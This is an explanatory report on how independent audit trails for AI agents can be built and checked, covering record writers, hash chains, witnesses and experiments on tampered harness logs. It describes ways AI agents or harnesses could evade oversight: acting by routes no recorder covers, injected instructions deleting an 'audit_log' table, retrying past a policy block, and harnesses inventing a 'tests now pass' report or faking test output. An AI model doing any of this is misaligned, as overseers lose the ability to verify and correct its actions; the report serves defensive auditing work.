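# Independent Audit Trails for AI Agents: Minimum Technical Conditions and How Outsiders Can Verify Them

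## AI agents, their records and what independence means

An AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software, with limited human approval of each step. Agents send messages, change files, query databases, make payments and hand parts of a task to other agents. An audit trail is an ordered set of records that lets someone reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, usually writes and keeps the trail. An independent audit trail is one that outsiders can check without relying on the operator's word.

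*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that most deployed agent systems cannot support a confident answer. They call the ability to give one accountability. Auditability, the property that makes accountability possible, means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar definition, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after a run. A detailed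 record is enough for reconstruction, but verification requires some reason to believe the record, which is much harder to provide.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into action. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. In practice "the agent" means both together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model at once. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that the code that calls the tools also records what happened, a fact central to most of this subject.

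A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, a request to search for otters consists of the method `tools/call`, the tool name `search` and the argument `otters`. Since the July 2026 version, the method and tool name also appear in the request's headers, so a gateway can route or refuse the call without reading the body. A gateway is a relay that traffic must pass through to reach a tool or the outside world, and the organisation that runs it can enforce rules and keep a log there. A log containing only the headers would show that the agent called an email tool, but not the recipient or the attachment.

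A session is the set of instructions, model calls, tool calls and results that belong to one stretch of work. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a managed service that keeps the session as an append-only log of all these events, from which a reader can reconstruct the whole run. Anthropic runs the harness in that service, so the company that supplies the model (the provider) produces the log, not the operator. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the protocol's own session identifier, so requests are no longer linked to each other unless the application passes an explicit handle. Without one, a tool's log may not show which calls belonged to the same task.

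### One email and everything that could record it

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a simple example that can introduce most of the vocabulary. A firm has a document agent that is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it.

An employee types a request into a chat window, and the chat software can log the words and the time. The harness adds its standing instructions to the request and sends both to the model. The provider may keep a copy of the model's input and output. Such copies can be good evidence. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a ledger the researchers kept outside the harness. The model replies with a tool call that names an email tool, a recipient and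 a file. The harness logs the tool call, and may also show the employee a confirmation box and log the click.

Other systems also keep records. In a firm that uses ordinary delegated-access software, the agent needs a permission (a grant) that a separate program, the authorization server, issues and logs. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, delivers the message and logs the account, the recipient, the time and a fingerprint of the attachment. The recipient's mail server then stores what arrived.

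One action can therefore leave half a dozen records of different things. The chat window records a click, the authorization server records a permission, and the mail gateway records a delivery. Only the harness log is meant to cover the whole sequence, and it comes from the component whose conduct is in question. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript by announcing a booking, although success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In Zhao's full version of the email case, the verdict depends on a message that the gateway delivered after a click in the chat window, even though the authorization server held no grant for it.

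A counterpart record is a record of the same action produced by a party or component that the agent and its harness do not control. The grant log and the mail gateway's log are both counterpart records, but both belong to the firm. Of the systems on the email's path, only the provider's and the recipient's are outside the firm.

### Debugging logs, monitoring data and audit trails

Software teams keep records for several purposes, and a record that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. Engineers write debugging logs to find faults. These logs hold errors, intermediate steps and anything else the developer thought useful, and they remain useful even if the team changes their format every month and deletes them after a week. Monitoring data, such as counts, response times and alerts, is for people watching the system as it runs. An audit trail is for someone who reads it later,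 was not present during the run and may have reasons to distrust everyone who was.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives developers a view of the record with detailed trajectories and errors, while the view for auditors must include the policy version in force, the scope of the agent's credentials, the versions of model and harness, and any overrides. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) complain that a traditional log typically records an execution event such as "payment executed" without linking it to the user's intent, the approval or the chain of delegation behind it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send a message, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log keeps only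 the final send, an auditor cannot tell whether the action ran cleanly or the agent got around the policy by retrying.

Recording more or better information in a log does not make it trustworthy. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that in a dispute eighteen months later a log can be complete, well formatted and intact and still prove nothing, because the operator's account of its own behaviour is what is in dispute. The post promotes its author's own open tool, but the argument does not depend on the tool. Kuehlewind and Birkholz reach the same conclusion from an engineering perspective. In their view, an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot by itself provide non-repudiation, which means proof that the party concerned cannot later deny.

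Current guidance mostly leaves record-keeping to the people whose conduct is being recorded. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build the logging, deployers to configure it and protect it from tampering, and whoever operates the orchestration layer to keep the trails of several agents coherent. These duties are sensible, but a trail that meets all of them may still rest entirely on the operator's own account.

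### Hashes and signatures

Two mathematical tools appear in nearly every proposal for protecting records. The first is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function takes an input of any size and returns a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, any change to the input gives a different one, and cryptographers design the function so that finding a second input with the same string is impractical. If the mail gateway and the agent both log the hash of an attachment, an auditor can later confirm that the two logs refer to the same document, even though neither contains it.

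If each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, the entries form a hash chain, and an edit to an old entry breaks every link after it. But whoever controls the whole log can make the edit and then recompute the later links. The usual remedy is a checkpoint, a short signed summary that gives the log's length and a hash computed from its contents. A party outside the operator's control, called a witness, stores or countersigns the checkpoint. A rewritten chain will no longer match it.

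A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the record's exact bytes.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signing offers less protection than it seems to if the operator holds the private key, because the operator can then sign a revised record as easily as the original. None of these levels ensures that what the recorder first wrote was true. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false entries as it ran, the log's hash chain still verified.

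Records have integrity if nobody has changed them since the recorder wrote them, and they are complete if every action in scope has a record. The tools above help with integrity. Numbering the entries helps a little with completeness, because a trail with entries 0 and 2 is visibly missing entry 1, but an action that never received a number leaves no gap. Zhao proves a general version of this problem. If all the records come from the audited party, no sound rule can conclude from them that every action complied, because the records would be the same if a violation had been left out. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a later paper on decision records, builds on this result.

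### Independent of whom, and against what

Calling a record "independent" means little without saying whom it is independent of. The agent cannot change the mail gateway's log, but the firm's directors can order changes to it at any time. A usable definition has to name a party and an act. A record is independent of a party, with respect to an act, when that party cannot commit the act without leaving a trace that somebody else holds. This extends a question from Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), who ask in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* whether the audited party, its provider or its host could have altered a piece of audit evidence without detection. The host is whoever runs the machines, which may be the operator or a cloud company.

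Most problems arise when a party omits a record, alters one afterwards, fabricates one, or withholds one from the auditor.

| Party | Omit | Alter | Fabricate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Acts by a route that no recorder covers | Edits a log file it has permission to write | Reports a tool result that never came back | Leaves a relevant file out when asked for its records |
| Operator | Switches logging off, or drops entries in the harness | Rewrites stored entries and recomputes the hash chain | Inserts an approval that nobody gave | Hands the auditor a selection |
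| Provider | Keeps no copy of some model calls | Rewrites its stored copy | Produces calls that never took place | Refuses to export, or lets the retention period lapse |
| Host | Stops the recorder, or loses a disk | Changes the storage underneath the log | Runs modified software that emits false records | Denies access to machines or backups |

Any of these omissions can happen without malice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured record loss in a ledger that several processes wrote to at the same time. The ledger silently lost 9.66% of the records with two writers and 31.32% with eight.

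The table's main use is to show which defences each cell needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander cover the columns on alteration and fabrication. Moving the log out of the agent's reach stops the agent from editing it. Signatures combined with outside witnesses expose an operator, host or provider that rewrites the record after committing to it, but not a provider that invents the record beforehand. Detecting that requires attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence of which software and configuration were running when the record was created. Nothing on Ghanem and Al-Bander's list detects a failure of the hardware vendor's own root of trust. Omission and withholding need other remedies. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or of collusion across all the roles.

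Naming the acts also makes clear what a proof covers. Zhao's model lets the audited party omit an action but assumes that it never records one it did not take. That assumption works for studying completeness, but it would be wrong for an operator that could gain from inventing activity, for example by billing a client for it.

One company can also fill several rows at once. Under a managed service, the provider runs the harness and often the machines too. This prevents the operator from quietly editing the session log but allows the provider to do so, which helps anyone who distrusts the operator and creates a new risk for anyone who distrusts the provider. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends never using "verified" on its own. It says a report should identify the validator, the evidence source and the validator's separation from the actor, and should state what the parties still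 share where full independence is impossible.

### What financial auditing means by independence

Accountants have worked on this problem for about a century. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies, and it covers the auditor and the evidence in separate places.

PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires the person doing the audit to be free of ties to the audited company, both in fact and in appearance. An auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would doubt the auditor's capacity for impartial judgment. The rule covers money, employment and relationships.

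Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A letter sent by a bank to the auditor is therefore more reliable than the same letter taken from the company's files. The standard also distinguishes occurrence (whether the recorded transactions happened) from completeness (whether the accounts include every transaction). Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality, which is also the forum author's point about longer logs.

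Companies often give auditors electronic information that they received from outside sources. Paragraph .10A, a recent addition that closely fits agent records, requires the auditor to find out how the company received and kept this information. The auditor must then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would have prevented modification. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An email provider's delivery log that the operator downloads and forwards is the same kind of information, because it came from outside but the audited party held it before passing it on. These standards bind auditors of financial statements and have no force over AI agents, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily.

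An audit can have either kind of independence without the other, and improving one does not improve the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a regulator-appointed auditor, about as independent as a person can be, who relies on the audited agent's self-reported logs and on the same model that drives the agent. Such an audit gets the lowest grade on their scale, whatever the auditor's mandate. Conversely, an internal team may examine records it could not have forged but have strong incentives to stay quiet about what it finds.

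### How far the separation must go

People disagree over whether separate teams inside one organisation are independent enough, or whether an outside party must hold part of the evidence.

The case for separate teams starts from ordinary internal control, in which one person approves a payment and another makes it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites two controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's security catalogue, one on separation of duties and one on protecting audit information from unauthorised change and deletion. Zhao takes the same view in a formal model, counting the authorization server and the mail gateway as independent writers because other teams in the firm run them, and assuming that the team behind the agent cannot alter what they hold. Financial auditing gives some support, since *AS 1105* treats a company's own information as more reliable when the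 company's controls over it work. Using separate teams is also cheap, because most firms already have the logs, and it keeps confidential material inside the firm.

The case for an outside holder is that if a client accuses the firm, the agent's log, the grant log and the delivery log all belong to the accused. Even if three teams with separate passwords keep those logs, they answer to the same management. Ghanem and Al-Bander hold that removing the operator's power to alter a record or keep two versions of it requires both signing and external witnessing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz only partially trust the store that holds the audit records. They want independent records from the services the agent used to corroborate its contents and, for consequential actions, registration in an append-only transparency log. Even Zhao's worksheet for the email case lists the lack of a checkpoint held outside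 the operator as a gap, and recommends finding an outside party to hold one.

Much of this disagreement disappears once each side specifies whom the records must be independent of. Records kept by a separate team within the operator are good evidence against a faulty agent, a careless harness or one team hiding what it did, which are probably the common cases. They are very little evidence against the operator as a whole. When the operator makes a claim to outsiders, the case for an outside record holder is stronger, because the operator is the party the outsiders doubt.

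An outside witness needs to store only the checkpoint, which is a few lines a day, and never sees a document. A checkpoint stored at midnight exposes any later edit to that day's entries, but it cannot reveal an email that nobody logged. To detect actions the operator left out of the log, the outsider has to hold a separate record of the action itself, such as the copy on the recipient's mail server.

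### Six conditions

The proposals above and others like them suggest six minimum conditions for an independent trail. These proposals address different adversaries, and not all of them include every condition. No law or standards body is known to have adopted the six as one list.

1. A separate writer: a component that the agent and its harness do not control records each consequential action.
2. Sufficient and linkable contents: the records hold the fields needed to judge an action, and identifiers that connect it to its session, its approval and any other agents involved.
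3. A test of completeness: somebody compares the trail with counterpart records, in both directions, to find what is missing and what is invented.
4. Outside evidence against later alteration: a witness holds checkpoints that a rewritten log would fail to match.
5. Proof of origin: signatures and attestation tie each record to the software and configuration that produced it.
6. An auditor who does not depend on the operator, for pay, for access or for the evidence.

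## Who writes the record

A log contains only what its writer recorded. In most agent systems the harness writes the log, so a later reader gets the harness's account of its own work and cannot confirm it from anything else in the file. Dai and colleagues call such a record hearsay.

The record can be wrong unintentionally. In 28 of their runs with SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, the model sent 412 tool calls, and the saved record lacked 37 of them. The harness had refused nearly all of these because the model sent several at once or because an argument was invalid. It returned each refusal to the model but did not record it. An auditor using the record to find out what the agent had tried and failed to do would have missed those attempts.

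An attacker can also target the log itself. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that summarises customer feedback. Instructions hidden in the feedback lead the model to issue a command to delete a database table called `audit_log`. If the agent's database account has permission to delete that table, the first serious misuse of the agent can also erase the evidence of it.

### Reading a record that only the harness wrote

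Dai and colleagues tested how much a reader could learn from such a record without having seen the run. They ran five coding harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) twice on each of fourteen programming tasks, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks re-created faults from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that actually writes data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Three models from different vendors then read the records. They had to identify the agent's steps and the fault, and determine whether the agent fixed it and whether anyone had altered the record. They also had to quote supporting passages, and a script labelled each passage by who had written it.

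Using the records, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None of them got above 17% when they had only the final code. Five human readers, working on one run of each task, named the fault in 11 of 14 runs.

All three models described more of their quoted passages as corroborated (87% to 96%) than the script's rules supported (41% to 69%). Those rules were generous because they counted tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the passages came from material that the harness had not written.

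To find out whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made 115 pairs of records. One copy in each pair was genuine, and the other had a message removed, rewritten or invented.

| Reader | Altered copies noticed | Genuine copies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 36.5% | 9.6% |

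Gemini's higher score came from flagging more of everything. The gap between its two columns is 43.5 points, exactly the same as Claude's.

Those alterations were made after the run, but a harness can also write a false record from the start. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying aider as it ran. In 14 runs, the modified harness left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph, not produced by the model, which said that the failing test and the whole test suite now passed. The hash chain over the harness's record verified every time, so it flagged none of the 28 false records. A comparison with a second record kept outside the harness flagged all 28 and raised no alarm on 28 unaltered aider records. The counts were the same when the researchers repeated the test with the harness cut off from the outside record.

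The hash chain worked as designed, since nobody changed these records after writing them. The readers' performance is more worrying. Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 runs. When the researchers asked it directly whether each record was faithful, it doubted all 14, because the paragraph mentioned a test run but the record contained no output from it. The missing replies were much harder to notice. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, and DeepSeek doubted more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones.

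### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

The same researchers examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found none that kept a record an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. Fourteen either kept no durable session record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. The other two, aider and DeepSeek's harness, kept append-only records, but each framework was still the only writer of its own record.

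Language models scored the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for every score. A model from a second vendor repeated the audit and also found no framework with an independently checkable record. Human annotators re-judged 33 scores and agreed with 26, but none of the 33 concerned this property, so only models have checked this finding. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. It also assessed the frameworks as shipped, and a company can put its own recorder around any of them.

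### Where a separate recorder can sit

The options differ in what they capture and in how easily an action can avoid them.

| Position | What it captures | What it misses | How an action gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the harness | Each tool call and its arguments | Whatever the tool does once it starts | A harness that skips the hook, or code that a tool launches |
| Gateway or proxy | Requests and replies on the routes it serves | Changes to local files, and traffic on other routes | A direct connection to the tool |
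| Sidecar (a helper process beside the agent) | What it intercepts, or copies from the harness | Anything the harness does not pass through it | Stopping the process, or writing to its store with its credentials |
| Operating system | Processes, file access and network connections | Purpose, approval and events on remote machines | Acting through a remote tool, or taking control of the machine |
| Tool or service provider | The request that arrived and what the service did with it | Attempts blocked earlier, and work in other services | Using a different service |

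Hooks are already common. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists them in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, all of which hold a tool call until the hook returns a decision. Because the framework runs the hook, text that misleads the model does not disable it. A hook is therefore a reasonable check on the model, but not on the harness, because it is part of the harness.

A gateway can have a similar weakness if it depends on the harness for its information. AEGIS consists of a small library inside the agent's process and a gateway outside it. The library intercepts each tool call, sends the tool name and arguments to the gateway, and holds the call until the gateway allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The gateway's log therefore depends on what the library sends. Yuan and colleagues treat both parts as trusted and exclude any call that the agent makes outside the patched software.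 Microsoft's *Securing MCP: A Control Plane for Agent Tool Execution* describes a comparable product with append-only, hash-chained logs that record every tool call, though this can only mean every call that goes through the control plane.

If the document agent from the email example can run code, it could upload the customer file to a website instead of emailing it, and the mail gateway would not log the upload. The operator can prevent this by blocking routes that bypass the log. In their later runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network namespace, an isolated partition of the machine's networking, and made the logging proxy its only way out. In 84 runs, no connection outside the proxy succeeded.

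A recorder in the operating system would catch the upload even if the other routes stayed open. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. An application's own trace can miss activity from scripts the agent writes on the fly, direct system calls and background processes, but the kernel handles all of it. However, kernel events give little information about what the activity means. *Agent-Warden* connects processes to files but does not claim to follow the exact bytes. Such a log would show that a process read the customer file and then opened a connection, but not whether the file's contents were sent or whether anyone had approved the upload.

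*Governed MCP* (2026) tries to get both kinds of information by moving the tool-call check into the kernel. The kernel receives the structured request, compares it with the tool's declared format and the agent's trust tier, and records every decision. This works for tools that the agent reaches through this check, but the kernel can't record what a remote tool does afterwards on someone else's machine.

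A sidecar's value depends on what it copies and which credentials it holds. Dai and colleagues ran a small process that copied the harness's record as the harness wrote it. Such a copy exposes any later edit, including all 115 altered records, but an entry that was false when written appears in both versions. Their first design also had a flaw that could easily occur in a real deployment. The sidecar and the recorder of outside events shared a database login, which the harness inherited, so the harness could have inserted rows in that recorder's name. No harness did so, and the researchers later gave each writer a separate role.

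The service that carries out an action is the hardest recorder to avoid, because the action cannot happen without it. For example, an agent cannot transfer money from a bank account without the bank. The service is also the only position in the table that is usually outside the operator's organisation. However, the bank's log will not contain the user's request or the internal approval, and if the agent uses an employee's login, the bank may be unable to tell which of them acted.

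### A ledger outside the harness

Since each position has gaps, Dai and colleagues combined two. A harness has to call a model and act on its environment, so they placed a recorder at each point. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. A second recorder logged the processes that ran and the files that changed. Both wrote to an append-only ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamped the ledger's latest entry.

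A script then compared the ledger with the harness's record, message by message. It counted a message missing from the record as an omission, and a message in the record with no match in the ledger as an invention or a rewrite. The recorders and the search for omissions took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each log format.

In the fairest test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs took place. On 84 new runs of three harnesses, driven by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 genuine records. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions named beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. The researchers reduced those 37 to one by adding exemptions after they had seen the data, which is why it matters that the rules for the new runs were fixed first.

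They later extended the stricter test to the remaining two harnesses, where the comparison caught 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms. That count needed a correction because the scoring script they had registered in advance could not read opencode's database export properly. The script found only 3 of 8 omissions, and a corrected reading found all 8.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the text had ever occurred. A one-line fix allowed each ledger entry to support only one message. It stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but raised false alarms on 2 of 21 genuine cline records.

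A harness can also give false output to both the model and the record. The researchers tested this by changing failing test output to passing output before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic could not reveal the change because it contained the same false output. The environment recorder, however, had stored the exit code of each test process, a number the operating system reports when a program ends. These codes revealed the false output in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

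Neither recorder can verify the prompts that a harness writes itself. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds only its exit code. Each model reader named the fault about as often with the ledger as without it, and the gain came from the mechanical comparison.

The design assumes that the operator, who controls the ledger and could rewrite it, is honest. The study's only protection against rewriting is the model provider's stored copy of each call. For the three harnesses in the main test, the provider returned all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger. For the two harnesses that receive the model's replies as a stream, it returned 192 of 268 calls from cline and 234 of 316 from opencode. An auditor who relied on the provider would have had no outside copy of about a quarter of those streamed calls.

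The study covered short coding tasks in a sandbox with one operator. It did not test agents that send email, make payments or work across several companies. For those agents, much of the evidence would be on machines the researchers' recorders could not reach. The study showed that a second record is technically easy to produce, at least for coding harnesses.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents, including rules on who should write the log. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not adopted it as a standard. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires six months later.

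The rules depend on a trust level from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4, for one that authenticates mutually with its counterparts under continuous monitoring. At L0 and L1, the agent may write its own records. From L2 up, where an outside authority has issued the agent's credentials, a component independent of the agent, such as a gateway, sidecar, middleware or external monitor, "should" write them. In IETF documents, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. A record written by an independent component must name that component, and readers must assume that the agent wrote any record that doesn't name one. The first record of a session should also state whether the recording is "self" or "independent".

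These declarations are useful because many current logs do not identify their writer. However, they define independence only in relation to the agent. Sharif goes further and states that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is true of a gateway itself, but the organisation that configures it may have strong incentives to do so.

In the draft's example, a payment agent sends £500 and a gateway writes the records. The identifiers of both end in `acme.example`, as do the addresses of the sanctions-screening and payment services, so a single fictional company runs all of them. Suppose the screening had found a match and the payment had gone through anyway. The agent could not remove the entry showing this, but Acme's staff could configure the gateway to leave it out, and Acme would have to answer to the regulator for the payment. Sharif's statement is reasonable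 for a faulty or manipulated agent, but it does not hold for an operator that runs its own recorder.

An appendix partly addresses this by recommending a second, append-only copy of the log, controlled by someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. But a compliance team is normally part of the operator. Even an outside auditor's copy would contain only what the gateway sent, so both copies would lack any event the gateway skipped.

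The draft is also inconsistent about signatures. Under its rules on independence, the recorder should sign with its own key, not the agent's. But in the section on signatures, each record is signed with the agent's private key, and the verifier checks it with the agent's public key. A later passage on forged entries treats only records signed with the agent's key as valid. A verifier that followed those steps would reject a correct signature from a separate gateway. If the gateway used the agent's key to pass the check, nobody could tell its records from ones the agent had written. Signatures are also optional, and none of the six records in the example has one.

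AEGIS similarly signs the gateway's records with a key belonging to each agent. A recorder counts as a separate writer only if it has a key that neither the agent nor its harness can use.

### Records written before and after an action

The new version of the draft requires each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. Sharif added this because a log written entirely afterwards could satisfy the earlier version without providing any evidence that a policy check could have blocked the agent. A refusal logged before execution is evidence that the check happened in time to stop the action.

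Under the new rules, a recorder must log a decision to refuse an action, or to refer it to a person, before execution. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the recorder must also write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or hands work to another agent. A second entry then gives the result and should refer to the first.

Recording an action before it runs also helps when something breaks. If the harness crashes halfway through a payment, the log still has an entry with no result, and an auditor who sees it can ask the bank what happened. A log written only afterwards would have no entry for the payment. But the earlier entry alone is evidence that the payment was permitted, not that it went through.

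The before-or-after label is still the recorder's own claim, and the draft's example shows how easily it can be wrong. The entry for the sanctions check has the label for "before execution" but also gives the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could know until the check had finished. The timestamps do not show when the entry was written, because the format uses them for the time of the event.

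An outside timestamping service could show that a record existed by a certain time. To confirm that the record preceded the action, an auditor would also need the time of the action from another source, such as the payment service. The draft makes outside timestamps optional and recommends them only at L3 and above.

### The cost of recording first

If a record must exist before an action runs, every action has to wait for the recorder. Yuan and colleagues measured this delay by sending 1,000 consecutive tool calls through AEGIS. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, with 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values, 8.1 for the median and 16.1 for the 95th percentile. These delays are small compared with a model call, which typically takes between one and thirty seconds. Nian and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the AEGIS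 paper, cite the AEGIS figures as evidence that checks before execution and tamper-evident logging are practical.

The measurement supports the first half of that claim better than the second. It covers extracting the arguments, making the round trip to the gateway, classifying the call and checking it against policy. Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or storing the record among the timed steps. Other work suggests that these steps add little. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) timed a similar control layer on 10,000 simulated traces, including writing the ledger entry. The median was 12.4 milliseconds, of which hashing and writing took 1.2. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds for a signed record, and *Governed MCP* reports 0.73 microseconds for adding a record to a hash chain inside the kernel.

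The recorder's distance from the agent probably matters more. The AEGIS test ran locally, with the gateway close to the agent, but a recorder run by another organisation would usually be across a network. Sharif puts the time for a request to an outside timestamping service at 50 to 200 milliseconds per record. That is short compared with a model call, but it would add up for an agent that makes thousands of small tool calls, so the draft recommends sending timestamp requests in batches. Batching weakens the guarantee, since an action may run before the timestamp for its record comes back.

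The AEGIS figures also leave out human approval. When AEGIS refers a call to a person, the agent stops and checks for an answer every two seconds for up to five minutes. The test did not cover many agents calling at once or a gateway failure. If the recorder goes down, the operator has to either stop its agents or let them act without a record, and an auditor would need to know which the system does.

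## What records must contain and how they link across tools and sessions

A separate recorder is of little use if it records the wrong things. Nian and colleagues derive what a record must contain from the verdict an auditor has to reach. The verdict covers an action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part corresponds to one of their five dimensions of auditability, and each dimension has two measures.

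| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of policy-relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries, approvals and handoffs, that the record shows; amount of activity in the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Share of policies that the record can settle; time from a violation to its detection |
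| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the originating person; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Strength of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it |

A record can do well on one of two paired measures and badly on the other. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries covers all the actions with almost no usable detail. A record that shows nine out of ten phases may be missing anywhere from one step to a thousand.

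Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven of these ten measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment, but they give no guidance on what those thresholds should be. Several measures also require a count of the agent's actual actions, so nobody can calculate them from the trail alone.

### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

Some rules are simple enough for a machine to check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking one against a record can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record lacks the information needed to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a field that none of the relevant records contains, the rule is undecidable, however many records there are. Deciding the rule takes every required field, and combining records cannot supply a field that all of them lack.

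Suppose the mail gateway from the email example logs the time, agent, recipient, attachment hash and delivery result of 10,000 emails, but not approvals. An auditor then cannot check any of the emails against the firm's rules on who may approve emails to competitors, whether external attachments were approved, or whether employees approved their own requests. If the firm has five rules in total, the auditor can check at most two, and another 10,000 entries in the same format would not help. The firm needs to add a field that names the approver and is tied to the exact email approved.

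The proposition covers only fields that are missing from every record. If one record in 10,000 had the approval field, the proposition would no longer apply, but the other 9,999 emails would be as hard to judge as before. An auditor therefore has to check each record for the required fields.

The Agent Audit Trail draft has a gap of this kind. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, so the entry for a tool call holds the tool's name and a hash of its parameters, which for an email include the recipient. An auditor could not tell from a valid trail whether any email went outside the firm. The draft lets the operator keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by record identifier, and an auditor could then use the hash to confirm that the operator had produced the right data. If the operator has deleted the data, the auditor can only guess the parameters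 and check whether the guess matches the hash.

### A minimum list of fields

In their draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz divide records into four types. Interaction records hold prompts, responses, approvals and refusals. Action records describe what took effect at a tool or service. Delegation records state who gave which authority to whom, and with what limits. Authorisation transition records capture each change in permission, such as a grant, an approval or a revocation. Sharif's draft instead uses a single format with twelve mandatory fields.

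| What the auditor needs | Agent Audit Trail, mandatory fields | Kuehlewind and Birkholz, example records |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the record, and time | `record_id`, `timestamp` | `event_id`, `timestamp` |
| Who acted | `agent_id`, `agent_version` | `actor` |
| On whose behalf | None | `on_behalf_of`, `delegation_chain` |
| Which task | `session_id`, for one session only | `trace_id`, across all participants |
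| What led to it | `parent_record_id`, the previous record in the same session | `parent_id`, the event that prompted this one |
| What was done | `action_type`, `action_detail` | `type`, with the target and operation |
| Permission in force | `trust_level` only | Scope and expiry |
| Result | `outcome` | None |
| When the recorder wrote it | `record_phase` | None |
| Link to the previous entry | `prev_hash` | None |

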